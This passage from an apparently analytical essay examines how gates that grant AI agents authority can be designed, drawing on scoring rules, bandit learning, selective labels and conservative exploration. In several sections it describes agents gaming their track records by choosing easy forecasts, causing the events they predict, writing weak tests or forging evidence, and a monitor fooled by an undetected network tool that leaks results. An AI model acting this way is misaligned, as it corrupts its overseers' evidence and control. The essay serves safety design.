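*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) deals more directly with an expert who cares which decision is made. The decision maker compensates the expert for decisions the expert likes less, which removes the reason to mislead. At a gate, the designer would reward the agent as much for a refusal as for an approval. The bonus would then be the same whatever the agent reported, so honesty would again be its best choice. But the designer would have to know how much acting is worth to the agent.

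Scoring an expert on accuracy can also distort which action they recommend. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same poor one. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, an honest prediction scores 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert recommends the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict.

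Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project, so that the expert gains when the decision turns out well. The price at which the expert stops buying shows how valuable the expert thinks the action is. But they prove that no scheme that encourages good recommendations can also strictly reward honesty about anything beyond that value, such as the probability of a particular outcome. This is a serious limitation if the gate's designer wants to know the chance of a disaster as well as the average result.

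### Records that an agent can shape

A track-record gate can ignore stated confidence, but an agent may still be able to influence which results enter the record. One way is to choose easy questions. Suppose an agent has no skill at predicting whether a share will rise or fall, so it is right half the time. In three forecasts out of ten, it instead predicts that the market will not move by more than some large amount, and it is right 99% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

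0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 50% = 64.7%

It would probably pass the 583-forecast test described earlier, which requires about 63.5%. If it honestly states 99% confidence in the easy forecasts and 50% in the others, it is also perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.73. That discrimination comes entirely from knowing which questions are easy, which doesn't help it choose trades. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honesty on each question but doesn't control which questions the agent answers.

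An agent can also score well by forecasting events and then causing them. If an event has a 50% chance, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. An agent that can cause the event can forecast 100% and get a perfect score of 0, even if the event harms its owner. For example, an agent that schedules a team's work could predict a missed deadline and then assign the work too late. Chen and colleagues mention work by Shi and others (2009) on scoring rules that encourage experts to intervene only in helpful ways.

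Preventing an agent from acting reduces its influence on the outcomes it predicts, but may not remove it. If the agent predicts that a customer will leave, and the sales staff respond by neglecting that customer, the forecast can come true because they read it. A fair test therefore needs outcomes that neither the agent nor its readers can affect. The closing price of a large company's shares nearly meets this requirement if the agent and its owner trade only small amounts.

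An agent may produce the evidence of its own competence. A programming agent that writes both a program and its tests can raise its pass rate by writing weaker tests. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (July 2026) notes that test results, error rates and execution histories often come from the same session that stands to gain authority from them. Genuine results are also limited evidence, because an agent can write excellent code and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

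### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

The response in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* is to let evidence decide how much of its permitted authority an agent may use, but not how much it could ever have. When a user grants authority, the grant fixes a ceiling, which is the set of all effects the agent may cause under that grant. It also fixes a smaller set with which the agent starts. The system can reduce the agent's authority at any time, but any other change needs evidence. At every step, the monitor applies the rule

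active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only what appears in both sets is allowed. Suppose an owner sets a ceiling of $10,000 per order in 20 named shares and starts the agent at $500 per order in five of them. Good results, or a forged record of them, can raise the agent to the full $10,000 and all 20 shares, but no further. Only a new grant from the owner can raise the ceiling.

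The paper calls this requirement the separation obligation. Every grant must fix a limit that nothing accepted as evidence of performance can raise. The paper's main proposition here is that if a system meets this obligation, the agent's effects stay below that limit whatever rule the system uses to judge evidence, even if an attacker controls all the evidence.

If performance can raise an agent's limit, and the agent can produce the evidence needed for promotion at every stage, the only guaranteed limit is that of the highest stage. If that stage grants full access, starting the agent with few permissions protects its owner no better than granting full access from the start.

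A designer can get a stronger guarantee by requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as an outside audit or a person's signature. In the trading example, orders above $2,000 might require the owner's approval of an independent test. Until the owner gives that approval, the agent cannot place orders above $2,000, however good its record looks.

An agent's authority also tends to reach the maximum and stay there, because the evidence that justified each increase remains on the record. The paper recommends removing permissions the agent has not used recently. This reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes but does not improve the guarantee against a dishonest agent, which can earn the permissions back the same way.

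#### What the ceiling leaves open

The ceiling does not show whether an agent is competent, and the paper gives no general method for setting the ceiling low enough to prevent serious harm without interrupting useful work. A limit on each action may also leave a large total at risk. At $10,000 per order, 100 bad orders can put $1 million at risk, so the owner also needs to limit the number of orders or the total amount. The paper's detailed model limits the number of actions.

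Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a secret file and send messages could leak the secret, even though each action alone stays below the ceiling.

The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. Every consequential action must pass through the monitor, the monitor must not underestimate what an action can do, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. In the paper's example, an agent gains a network tool that the monitor doesn't detect. Working from outdated information, the monitor applies its rule correctly and approves what looks like a local software test, but the test sends its results to an outside server. The paper contains proofs but no measurements, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice.

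### What each remedy costs

To protect honest reporting, Lovén and colleagues propose either separating the part of the system that acts from the part that reports confidence, or agreeing in advance which tasks the agent will hand over and enforcing that agreement. Assigned questions and ceilings address the problem of an agent shaping its own track record.

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs |
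|---|---|---|
| Separate reporter | Removes the reporter's reward for approval | A second model that knows as much as the agent, and the value of blocked tasks |
| Enforced commitment | Sends tasks below the standard to someone else | A reliable means of enforcement and a competent person or system to take over |
| Assigned questions | Stops the agent from filling its record with easy cases | A supply of relevant questions, and possibly the exclusion of agents that are good only at some of them |
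| Authority ceiling | Limits the harm after a false promotion | Useful work above the ceiling, even if the agent is competent |

A separate reporter earns reward only for accuracy, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. It can still be wrong, as the overconfident code reviewers described earlier were.

A reporter with an excellent calibration score may also let through a substantial number of actions just below the standard. Lovén and colleagues show that the score penalty falls with the square of the reporter's error, while the share of tasks that wrongly pass falls only in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter, but cuts the share of wrongly passed tasks only to about half.

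Enforced commitment preserves more of the work, because a person or a more capable system takes over the tasks the agent cannot do reliably. But the model assumes something forces the agent to report honestly, and getting honest reports is the problem the remedy is supposed to solve. Checking reports against outcomes can take thousands of cases. Enforcement is easier when the agreement depends on facts others can check, such as the type of task or the amount of money. The takeover also fails if busy reviewers approve whatever reaches them.

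A test with assigned questions can exclude an agent that knows when not to act. The trading agent that can identify its good days in advance would still fail a test of average accuracy if it had to forecast every day. A better test would require a probability for every day and separately check whether the forecasts above the threshold succeed often enough. The agent could not leave out its failures, and it would still get credit for knowing when to trade.

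A ceiling can also change how much evidence the gate requires, depending on what it limits. In the earlier case, a false promotion does nine times as much harm as holding back a competent agent, so the gate requires a 90% probability of competence. Halving the maximum order size halves both the loss from an incompetent agent and the gain from a competent one, so the requirement stays at 90%, although less money is at risk. A ban on borrowing that cut the loss by two thirds and left the gain unchanged would lower the requirement to 75%.

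## What does an agent fail to learn while it may not act?

If an agent can get some evidence only by acting, a gate can keep it from ever getting that evidence. Whether this happens depends on which outcomes the agent can see. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, distinguishes full feedback, in which a learner sees the result of every action it could have taken, from bandit feedback, in which it sees only the result of the action it took. Bandit feedback is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler who plays one machine does not find out what the others would have paid.

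An investor has full feedback because exchanges publish the prices of all shares, including those the investor did not buy. A news website that shows a reader one headline has bandit feedback, because it cannot tell whether the reader would have clicked on another. A shop that sells a coat for $100 has feedback somewhere in between, because it learns that the customer would also have paid $90, but not whether they would have paid $110.

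Barring an agent from acting reduces its learning only a little when it gets full feedback, as the share-trading agent does on its daily forecasts, but can stop its learning altogether when it gets bandit feedback. Most work that people might give to an agent lies between these extremes.

| Activity | What the agent can learn without acting | What it can learn only by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Small share trades | Whether its forecasts come true | Whether its orders go through, and at what price |
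| Software changes | Whether a change passes tests in a copy of the program | How the change works with real users and live data |
| Negotiation | What terms other people agreed | How the other party would answer its own offer |
| Medical treatment | How patients respond to the treatments doctors choose | How a patient would respond to a different treatment |

Software is closer to full feedback than negotiation is, because a programmer can try a change on a copy and discard it. Medical treatment is the standard example of bandit feedback in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

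### When an order moves the price

Share trading gives full feedback only while the agent's orders are too small to affect the price. A large purchase uses up the cheapest shares on offer and pushes the price up, and selling the shares pushes it down. This effect is called market impact.

Suppose a trading agent is right 65% of the time and gains an average of 0.1% per trade after costs. If larger orders add another 0.2% in market impact, the break-even accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. The agent then loses an average of 0.1% per trade, although its forecasts are as good as before.

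A trading agent cannot learn from published prices how much its own orders would move the market, because those prices don't include the effect of its orders. It can make a rough estimate from other people's trades, but it can measure its own impact only by placing orders. Large-scale trading is like negotiation in this respect, because the result depends on how others respond to what the agent does.

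### What missing feedback costs

The apple tasting problem shows how much missing feedback can hurt a learner. The learner decides which apples to eat and finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it. Eating a bad apple and leaving a good one both count as mistakes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) compare this to hiring, where a company learns much more about the applicants it interviews than about those it turns away.

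Suppose there are 10,000 apples, 100 each of 100 varieties, and at most one variety is good. If the learner found out whether each apple was good, including the ones it rejected, it would make at most one mistake, because it could reject apples until one turned out to be good and then eat the rest of that variety. When it learns only about the apples it eats, it can try one of each variety and eat up to 100 bad apples, or eat none and possibly miss 100 good ones. No strategy can guarantee an average of fewer than 50 mistakes.

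In this example, the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples. Devale and colleagues prove that this is one of four possible patterns when some rule in a known set correctly separates good apples from bad. In the easiest problems the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, and in the hardest it grows in proportion to the number of apples. Their learner may taste whichever apples it likes, in any order, but an agent that is not yet allowed to act cannot taste any.

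### How a run of bad luck becomes permanent

In a learning trap, an agent does not act because it is uncertain, and it stays uncertain because it does not act. A gate can create such a trap by reacting to a short run of bad results.

Suppose an agent negotiates purchases with the same payoffs as the share trades, so 60% of its deals must succeed for it to break even. After every 20 deals, the gate permanently bars the agent if fewer than 10 of them succeeded. The table compares a competent agent with an incompetent one.

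| True success rate | Chance of exclusion after one batch | Chance of exclusion within ten batches | Average number of batches until exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5% | 42% | 19 |
| 55% | 25% | 94% | 4 |

The incompetent agent makes about 80 deals before the gate excludes it, and loses about 8% of the stake. Letting it act was a mistake, but its deals provided the evidence needed to exclude it. When the gate excludes the competent agent, no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake, and its owner misses a profit equal to the whole stake over the next 1,000 deals.

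With full feedback, the same rule would do much less harm, because an excluded forecaster could keep making forecasts and a competent one would have a 95% chance of passing the next batch. Even without full feedback, a gate can avoid the trap by demoting an agent instead of barring it. In Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice, for example, a demoted agent still drafts work for a person to review, so its record can recover.

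### The hot stove effect

Organisations and people have the same problem, which Denrell and March (2001) call the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove or a cold one.

Denrell and March argue that repeating successes is enough to make a learner look cautious, even if it doesn't dislike risk. The learner keeps choosing options it overestimates and so discovers its error, but it stops choosing options it underestimates, so those errors remain. This creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, which are more likely to look worse at first than they really are.

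The bias arises even if the learner keeps trying an option but tries it less after poor results. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Across learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59% of learners have a negative final average.

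The bias arises because later trials correct a good start more than a bad one. After a first average of +1, ten more trials bring the expected final average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, a single extra trial brings it only to −2/3. The bias is also proportional to the standard deviation of the results, so it is five times as large when the standard deviation is 5 as when it is 1. An agent that is allowed to act less after bad results will therefore tend to underrate actions with variable payoffs.

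Correctly allowing for sample size only partly solves the problem. Denrell shows that learners who do this have beliefs that are right on average. But when good early results lead to larger samples, most of these learners still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

Reacting more slowly reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that it also prolongs bad choices. If the gate used batches of 100 deals and barred any negotiating agent with fewer than 50 successes in a batch, the competent agent would have less than a 0.1% chance of being excluded per batch. But the incompetent agent would make about 740 deals before being excluded and lose roughly 74% of the stake, compared with 8% under the original rule.

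### Learning by setting prices

The economist Michael Rothschild examined a similar problem in 1974. He compared a seller who does not know how much customers will pay to a gambler facing a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each price is a lever, and the seller sees only whether the customer buys at the price on offer.

*Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) reduces this problem to two sales. Suppose each customer will pay at most either $52 or $100, and the seller thinks every share of $100 customers, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. A price of $52 always results in a sale, while a price of $100 earns $50 on average, so the higher price looks slightly worse.

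But the higher price also gives the seller information. If the first customer pays $100, the chance that the second will do so rises to two thirds, and the seller should ask for $100 again. If the first refuses, the chance falls to one third, and the seller should ask for $52. On average, the two sales earn

50 + ½ × 66.67 + ½ × 52 = $109.33

Charging $52 both times earns $104. A seller who starts with the $100 offer instead gives up $2 on the first sale and gains $7.33 on the second. A decision gate that compares only each action's immediate value with that of the fallback would block the $100 offer, because it ignores the value of what the seller learns.

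However, learning is not always worth what the agent gives up for it. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best long-run plan may never learn the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010). At some point, the expected benefit of another experiment may be less than the value of the sales it would lose. A gate that leaves an agent ignorant is therefore too strict only if the missing evidence would have been worth more than the losses from collecting it.

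#### Acting without learning

An agent can also learn nothing even when it is allowed to act. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so the seller cannot learn which one is right from sales at this price.

A seller who thinks the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being right, and who considers only the next sale, will charge exactly 1. The result does not change the seller's belief, so the seller keeps charging 1 indefinitely. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 6% to 8% of the possible revenue. A gate could have the same effect if it allowed an agent only one safe, uninformative action, such as offering every customer the standard price.

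In a negotiation, the other party may also hide what the agent needs to learn. Loginova and Taylor show that a customer who expects to return may refuse a high price they would be willing to pay, to avoid being charged that price next time. The seller then learns less from a refusal, and often does best by setting a price that reveals nothing about what the customer would pay. An agent that is allowed to negotiate may therefore still not get useful evidence, and a record of negotiations with one-time customers may not apply to regular ones.

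### An agent that never starts

A learning trap can occur without an early failure. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July, presents a simulation in which one agent never acted. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

The essay responds to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that we understand the long-run effects of our actions too poorly to say which are better for the world overall. In the main simulation, agents had 500 chances to choose one of ten projects or a safe option worth zero. The projects' true values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half did harm. An agent received a noisy signal of a project's value only after choosing it.

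| Agent | How it chose | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Used a single set of probabilities and explored in proportion to its uncertainty | about 661 |
| Free-choosing | Used a range of starting beliefs and chose at random among options not clearly worse than another | about 670 |
| Defaulting | Used the same range but chose a project only if even its most pessimistic estimate was above zero | 0 |

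The defaulting agent never acted in 300 runs, while always choosing the best project would have earned about 770 on average. The free-choosing agent started with the same uncertainty, but the number of options it considered acceptable fell from 11 to one. It did as well as the precise agent, so the defaulting agent's losses came from its rule for handling uncertainty rather than from the uncertainty itself.

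The defaulting agent could never act, because its most pessimistic starting estimate for every project was −1.5 and only acting could change that estimate. This follows logically from the rule, so repeating the simulation 300 times adds nothing to the finding. The same result applies to any gate that requires a favourable worst-case estimate before the agent has had any chance to collect evidence.

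#### Where the argument for acting stops

According to the essay, though, acting has no such advantage when nobody ever sees the outcome. In a second simulation, agents chose once between two actions with equal and opposite effects. Those that acted on a best guess did no better than a coin toss.

A third model compares staying with a familiar activity worth 1 per step with trying an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar activity is worth 2 per step with probability p. Otherwise it does harm worth 50 the first time, and the agent returns to the familiar activity. Over T steps, trying it is better on average if

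p > 51 / (T + 51)

With 100 steps, p must exceed about 34%, but with 500 it must exceed only 9%. Opening a gate is therefore worth more the longer the agent can use what it learns. If its developers plan to replace it soon, the agent may not have time to make up for large losses in a trial.

DiGiovanni replies that he never recommended inaction as a default. That answers the essay's criticism of his view, but it does not defend a gate whose fallback is to do nothing. His other objections apply better to such a gate. He argues that one attempt may reveal some, but not all, of the considerations that determine whether an action does good overall, and that we may not know how long we will benefit from the knowledge. The third model assumes that a single attempt reveals everything and that the harm has a known limit, but a real agent might complete its trial safely and still cause a rare disaster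 later. In response, dan.pandori agrees that DiGiovanni does not strongly favour inaction, and says they mainly disagree about how much we can learn about long-run effects.

### Running the agent in shadow mode

The most obvious way to collect evidence safely is shadow mode, which runs an agent on live inputs and records its decisions without carrying them out. This works well when the outcome can be observed without the agent acting. When it can't, shadow mode runs into the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have returned.

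*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in lending. Suppose loan officers decide on 1,000 applications while an AI system runs in shadow mode.

| Decision | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 550 | 50 |
| Only the officers approve | 50 | 16 |
| Only the AI approves | 150 | unknown |
| Both refuse | 250 | unknown |

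The records support the AI's decision to reject 50 applicants whom the officers accepted, since 32% of them defaulted. They provide no outcomes for the 150 applicants whom only the AI would have accepted. If all 150 repaid, 7.1% of the AI's borrowers would default, and if none did, 28.6% would. The officers' default rate is 11%, so the AI could be much better or much worse than the officers.

D'Amour shows that this uncertainty grows in proportion to the share of cases that the AI would approve and the live system refuses, which is 15% here. Processing more applications does not reduce the uncertainty. Shadow mode can therefore show that an agent should do less than the current system, but not that it can safely do more. If the fallback is to do nothing and outcomes appear only after an action, shadow mode provides no outcomes for any of the agent's proposals.

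Differences between human decision-makers can help. Contraction, a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the cases that the most lenient people accepted. The algorithm rejects the riskiest of these until its acceptance rate matches a stricter person's, and the method then compares their failure rates. D'Amour discusses a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to people working with or without AI assistance. Because the two groups approve somewhat different cases, their combined results can narrow the range of possible answers. A single gate with a fixed rule lacks this variation.

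Shadow mode also cannot test whether an agent would recover from its own mistakes during a long task. A driving system that runs in the background while a person drives can compare each of its steering decisions with the driver's. But once the system would have turned left and the driver turns right, the rest of the recording shows the consequences of the driver's choice. If they disagree on 1% of decisions, and each disagreement is independent of the others, about 63% of trips with 100 decisions will include at least one disagreement.

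### Paper trading and simulators

Paper trading is shadow mode with an imaginary account. The software records trades at live prices and calculates what the agent would have earned. This is a good test of forecasts, and it avoids the leaks of future information that can spoil backtests. But the software uses an assumed price for each order. It may record a purchase that would not have gone through in the real market, or leave out the market impact that makes a large order unprofitable.

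The strategy scores in the minority game have the same weakness, because they don't account for how one more trader would affect which side was in the minority.

To measure how well paper results predict live ones, a designer has to run the same agent both ways over the same period. DX Research Group's two fleets do not provide this comparison, because the real-money fleet and the mostly simulated one traded different assets in different months. A designer can use paper trading to reject agents that lose money even under favourable assumptions. A paper profit is weaker evidence, especially if it is smaller than the likely error in the assumed costs.

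A simulator also generates the consequences of the agent's actions. The agent can make mistakes and recover from them, but it learns only about the world the designer built. A simulated customer who always answers honestly will not prepare a negotiating agent for one who refuses good offers to get a better price next time. Even an accurate simulator may not run long enough to show harm that appears only several steps later, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

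### Learning from old records

An organisation may have years of records of other people's or systems' decisions, and these can show how a new agent would have performed. The standard method gives more weight to past actions that the new agent would choose more often than the old system did. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the formula as

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

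In case i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the old system took and rᵢ is the result. The old system chose that action with probability π₀, and the new agent would choose it with probability π. The formula is an inverse-probability estimator because it divides by π₀.

Suppose the old system chose action A in 80% of cases, with a result of 1 each time, and action B in 20%, with a result of 3. To evaluate an agent that always chooses B, the formula gives the A cases a weight of zero and the B cases a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. In 100 cases, this gives

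(20 × 5 × 3) / 100 = 3

This is the right answer, although the old system seldom chose B.

The method fails for an action C that a gate never allowed, because the old probability of C is zero and the records contain no cases of it. An agent that always chose C would get an estimate of zero, whatever C was worth. An agent that chose B half the time and C the other half would get an estimate of 1.5, all of it from B. If C's true result is 5, that agent is worth 4. If it is −10, the agent is worth −3.5, and the estimate makes a harmful agent look useful.

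Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimator's average error equals the expected result of the missing actions, with its sign reversed. More data does not reduce this error, because the records will never contain those actions. In one of their examples, results range from −1 to 0, with a good policy averaging −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unrecorded actions 60% of the time, the estimator scores those choices as zero, the best possible result. The bad policy can then look as good as the good one, even with unlimited data.

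A strict gate produces especially poor records for this purpose because its decisions are not random. If it blocks every order above $10,000, the data contain no orders above that amount. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the records include every factor that affects the outcome.

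Sachdeva and colleagues test three partial remedies.

| Remedy | What it means for an action the gate never allowed |
|---|---|
| Ban actions that are missing from the records | The action stays forbidden, even if similar actions worked well |
| Estimate the missing results from similar cases | The answer depends on whether the cases really are similar |
| Allow only policies that rarely choose missing actions | The possible error is smaller, but the action's value remains unknown |

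Researchers found that limiting the choice of policies was particularly effective, and easier to compute than banning untried actions. Limiting policies can help a designer choose a better agent from existing records, but the designer still does not learn how an untried action would turn out. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) therefore combines old records with new trials, which supply the missing results.

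## How much exploration can be allowed at limited risk?

The simplest way out of a learning trap is a gate that sometimes opens at random, like the one in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*. That system has five types of trade, such as buying after a fall or buying near a record high, and gives each type a fixed confidence c. To pass the gate on its record, a type needs a past win rate above

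0.45 + 0.10 × (1 − c)

The confidences range from 0.60 to 0.75, so the thresholds lie between 47.5% and 49%. If a type of trade falls below its threshold, a trade of that type still goes through with a fixed probability ε (epsilon), which is 0.1 in testing.

The gate in the previous section permanently barred the negotiating agent if fewer than 10 of its 20 deals succeeded. If the gate instead let through one in ten of a failing agent's proposals, the agent would complete another 20 deals in about 200 proposals. A competent agent, which succeeds 65% of the time, would then have a 95% chance of meeting the same standard and being readmitted. An incompetent one, which succeeds 55% of the time, would lose about 2% of the stake over those 200 proposals, compared with 20% if all of them went through. It would also have a 75% chance of being readmitted, so readmission needs a stricter test than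 10 out of 20.

Random opening limits how often an agent acts, but not how much damage a single action can do. If one deal could bankrupt the owner, opening the gate 10% of the time would only postpone the bankruptcy. If ε stays fixed at 10%, the losses also never stop, because the gate still opens one time in ten for a type of trade that always loses money.

The researchers tested the trading system on 100 US shares from 2015 to 2024. In each of 34 rounds, the agent learned from a year of data and then traded for a quarter. It earned 0.55% a year, not distinguishable from zero, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 earned 13.2%. The agent's largest fall was only 2.8%, compared with 23.8% for the fund, but the agent kept most of its money in cash. At this level of performance, a test would need about 540 quarters (135 years) of trading to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

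These results provide little evidence about random opening. Only 46.5% of the 140 test trades made money, which is below every threshold the gate applied, but the researchers did not report the random trades separately or compare different values of ε. The agent also did not learn during the test quarters, so random trades then carried the risk of exploration without helping it learn.

### Paying for trials out of a budget

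A gate can control the total cost of exploration by making the agent earn the right to take risks. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue. Their rule is that after every round t,

total expected reward ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ₀ is the average reward from the default option, such as the current website, and α is the share of that reward the company is willing to lose. The default plays the same role as the reference behaviour in Dual-Frontier, but the limit applies to the running total rather than to each decision.

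Suppose the present page earns an average of $0.50 per visitor and α is 10%. The company must then average at least $0.45 per visitor. Each visitor who sees the old page adds $0.05 to a budget for trials. A new page might earn nothing, so showing it to one visitor could use up $0.45, and nine visitors to the old page pay for one trial. Trials become cheaper as evidence accumulates:

| Lowest plausible earnings of the new page | Budget used per trial | Old-page visitors needed per trial |
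|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.45 | 9 |
| $0.30 | $0.15 | 3 |
| $0.40 | $0.05 | 1 |
| $0.45 or more | none | 0 |

The algorithm, Conservative UCB (upper confidence bound), first picks the option with the highest plausible reward. It then calculates what the budget would be if this option and every option tried so far earned only their lowest plausible rewards. If the result is at least zero, the algorithm tries the option. Otherwise it uses the default.

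The algorithm recalculates the whole budget each time, so good evidence about the new page also lowers the estimated cost of past trials. In this example, after 900 visitors to the old page and 100 to the new one, the budget is zero if the new page might earn nothing. If its lowest plausible earnings then rise to $0.30 per visitor, the 100 earlier trials add $30 to the budget, enough for another 200 trials.

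Wu and colleagues measure the cost of caution by regret, which is the difference between what the algorithm earns and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. With high probability, the regret after n rounds with K alternatives is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. An ordinary UCB algorithm has regret of the order of the first term, so the second is the price of the safety rule. Halving α doubles that price, but the price barely grows over time, so it becomes a smaller and smaller part of each round's earnings. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm that obeys the rule pays a price of the order of K / (αμ₀). Saving up the whole budget first and exploring afterwards is considerably worse, because it multiplies the regret instead of adding to it.

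The guarantee covers expected rewards, so an unlucky run can still push actual revenue below the limit. It also depends on a default that earns something. If a trading agent's fallback is to stay out of the market, μ₀ is zero and the budget never grows. If the fallback is an index fund returning 10% a year, an α of 10% allows the trials to cost 1% of the money a year. In the earlier example, a wrong forecast loses 1.2% of the stake after costs, so the budget would not cover even one losing trade with the full amount, but it would cover about eight a year if each used a tenth of the money.

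*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that simple changes to the safety check and to how the agent chooses an option can improve performance significantly. Conservative exploration is harder when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may not add to the budget immediately, because the agent's earlier actions may have left it in a worse position. For example, if an experimental offer annoys a customer, the standard offer may earn less than usual the next day.

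Old records can also reduce the risk of changing policy. High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses one part of the records to choose a new policy and another to calculate a lower confidence bound on its value. The new policy replaces the old one only if that bound exceeds a set standard.

In the earlier example of learning from records, the old system chose action A 80% of the time, with a result of 1, and action B 20% of the time, with a result of 3. Its average result was 1.4. The table shows 95% lower bounds for two candidates, calculated with the inverse-probability formula and a normal approximation.

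| New policy | Estimated value | Lower bound with 20 records | Lower bound with 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose B 40% of the time | 1.8 | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| Always choose B | 3.0 | 0.79 | 2.01 |

With 20 records, neither candidate beats the old system's 1.4 with enough certainty, so the old system stays in use. With 100 records, both do. The uncertainty is larger for the policy that departs further from past behaviour. An agent can extend its range of actions in steps, because each new policy produces records of actions that the last one seldom took. But some policy still has to take an action for the first time before there is any record of it.

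### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

A risk budget relies on later rewards making up for a bad trial. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem, "Heaven or Hell", in which they cannot. An agent chooses between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by trying one. No learning method can therefore guarantee a good result.

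*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from its situation at that point. This is a fairly weak standard, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

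The theorem has two conditions. The agent must be asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, meaning that its prospects come to match the best available with probability 1. And its real environment must contain no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings it ever closer to maximal rewards forever. Then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

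If the event is the agent's destruction, an agent that escapes it must eventually lose the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its normal freedom to act. They accept that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had that ability. They call an event "accessible" if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and a fixed course of action from there would cause the event with at least some minimum probability.

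The proof depends on the agent's need to keep trying everything. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action after 1,000 attempts. Its experience would be consistent with an environment in which attempt 1,001 brings maximal rewards forever. Since the agent must do well in that environment too, it can never stop trying. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of survival is 37% over 100 attempts, 0.7% over 500, and zero over unlimited attempts.

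A slightly weaker version holds for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. Either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop making up a steady share of the agent's time.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, so it does not show that a particular agent will be destroyed within its working life. It also does not cover agents that are allowed to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an untested one that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, one trial at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%, and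 one more trial would lower the expected value to at most 0.46. The agent does best to stop, though it may miss a large reward.

A designer therefore has to give up on building an agent that eventually finds the best behaviour in any possible world. Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest aim of doing at least as well as a trusted mentor.

### Asking instead of trying

An agent with a helper can learn about an action without taking it first. The helper may show what to do, take over for a step, or reveal the right answer.

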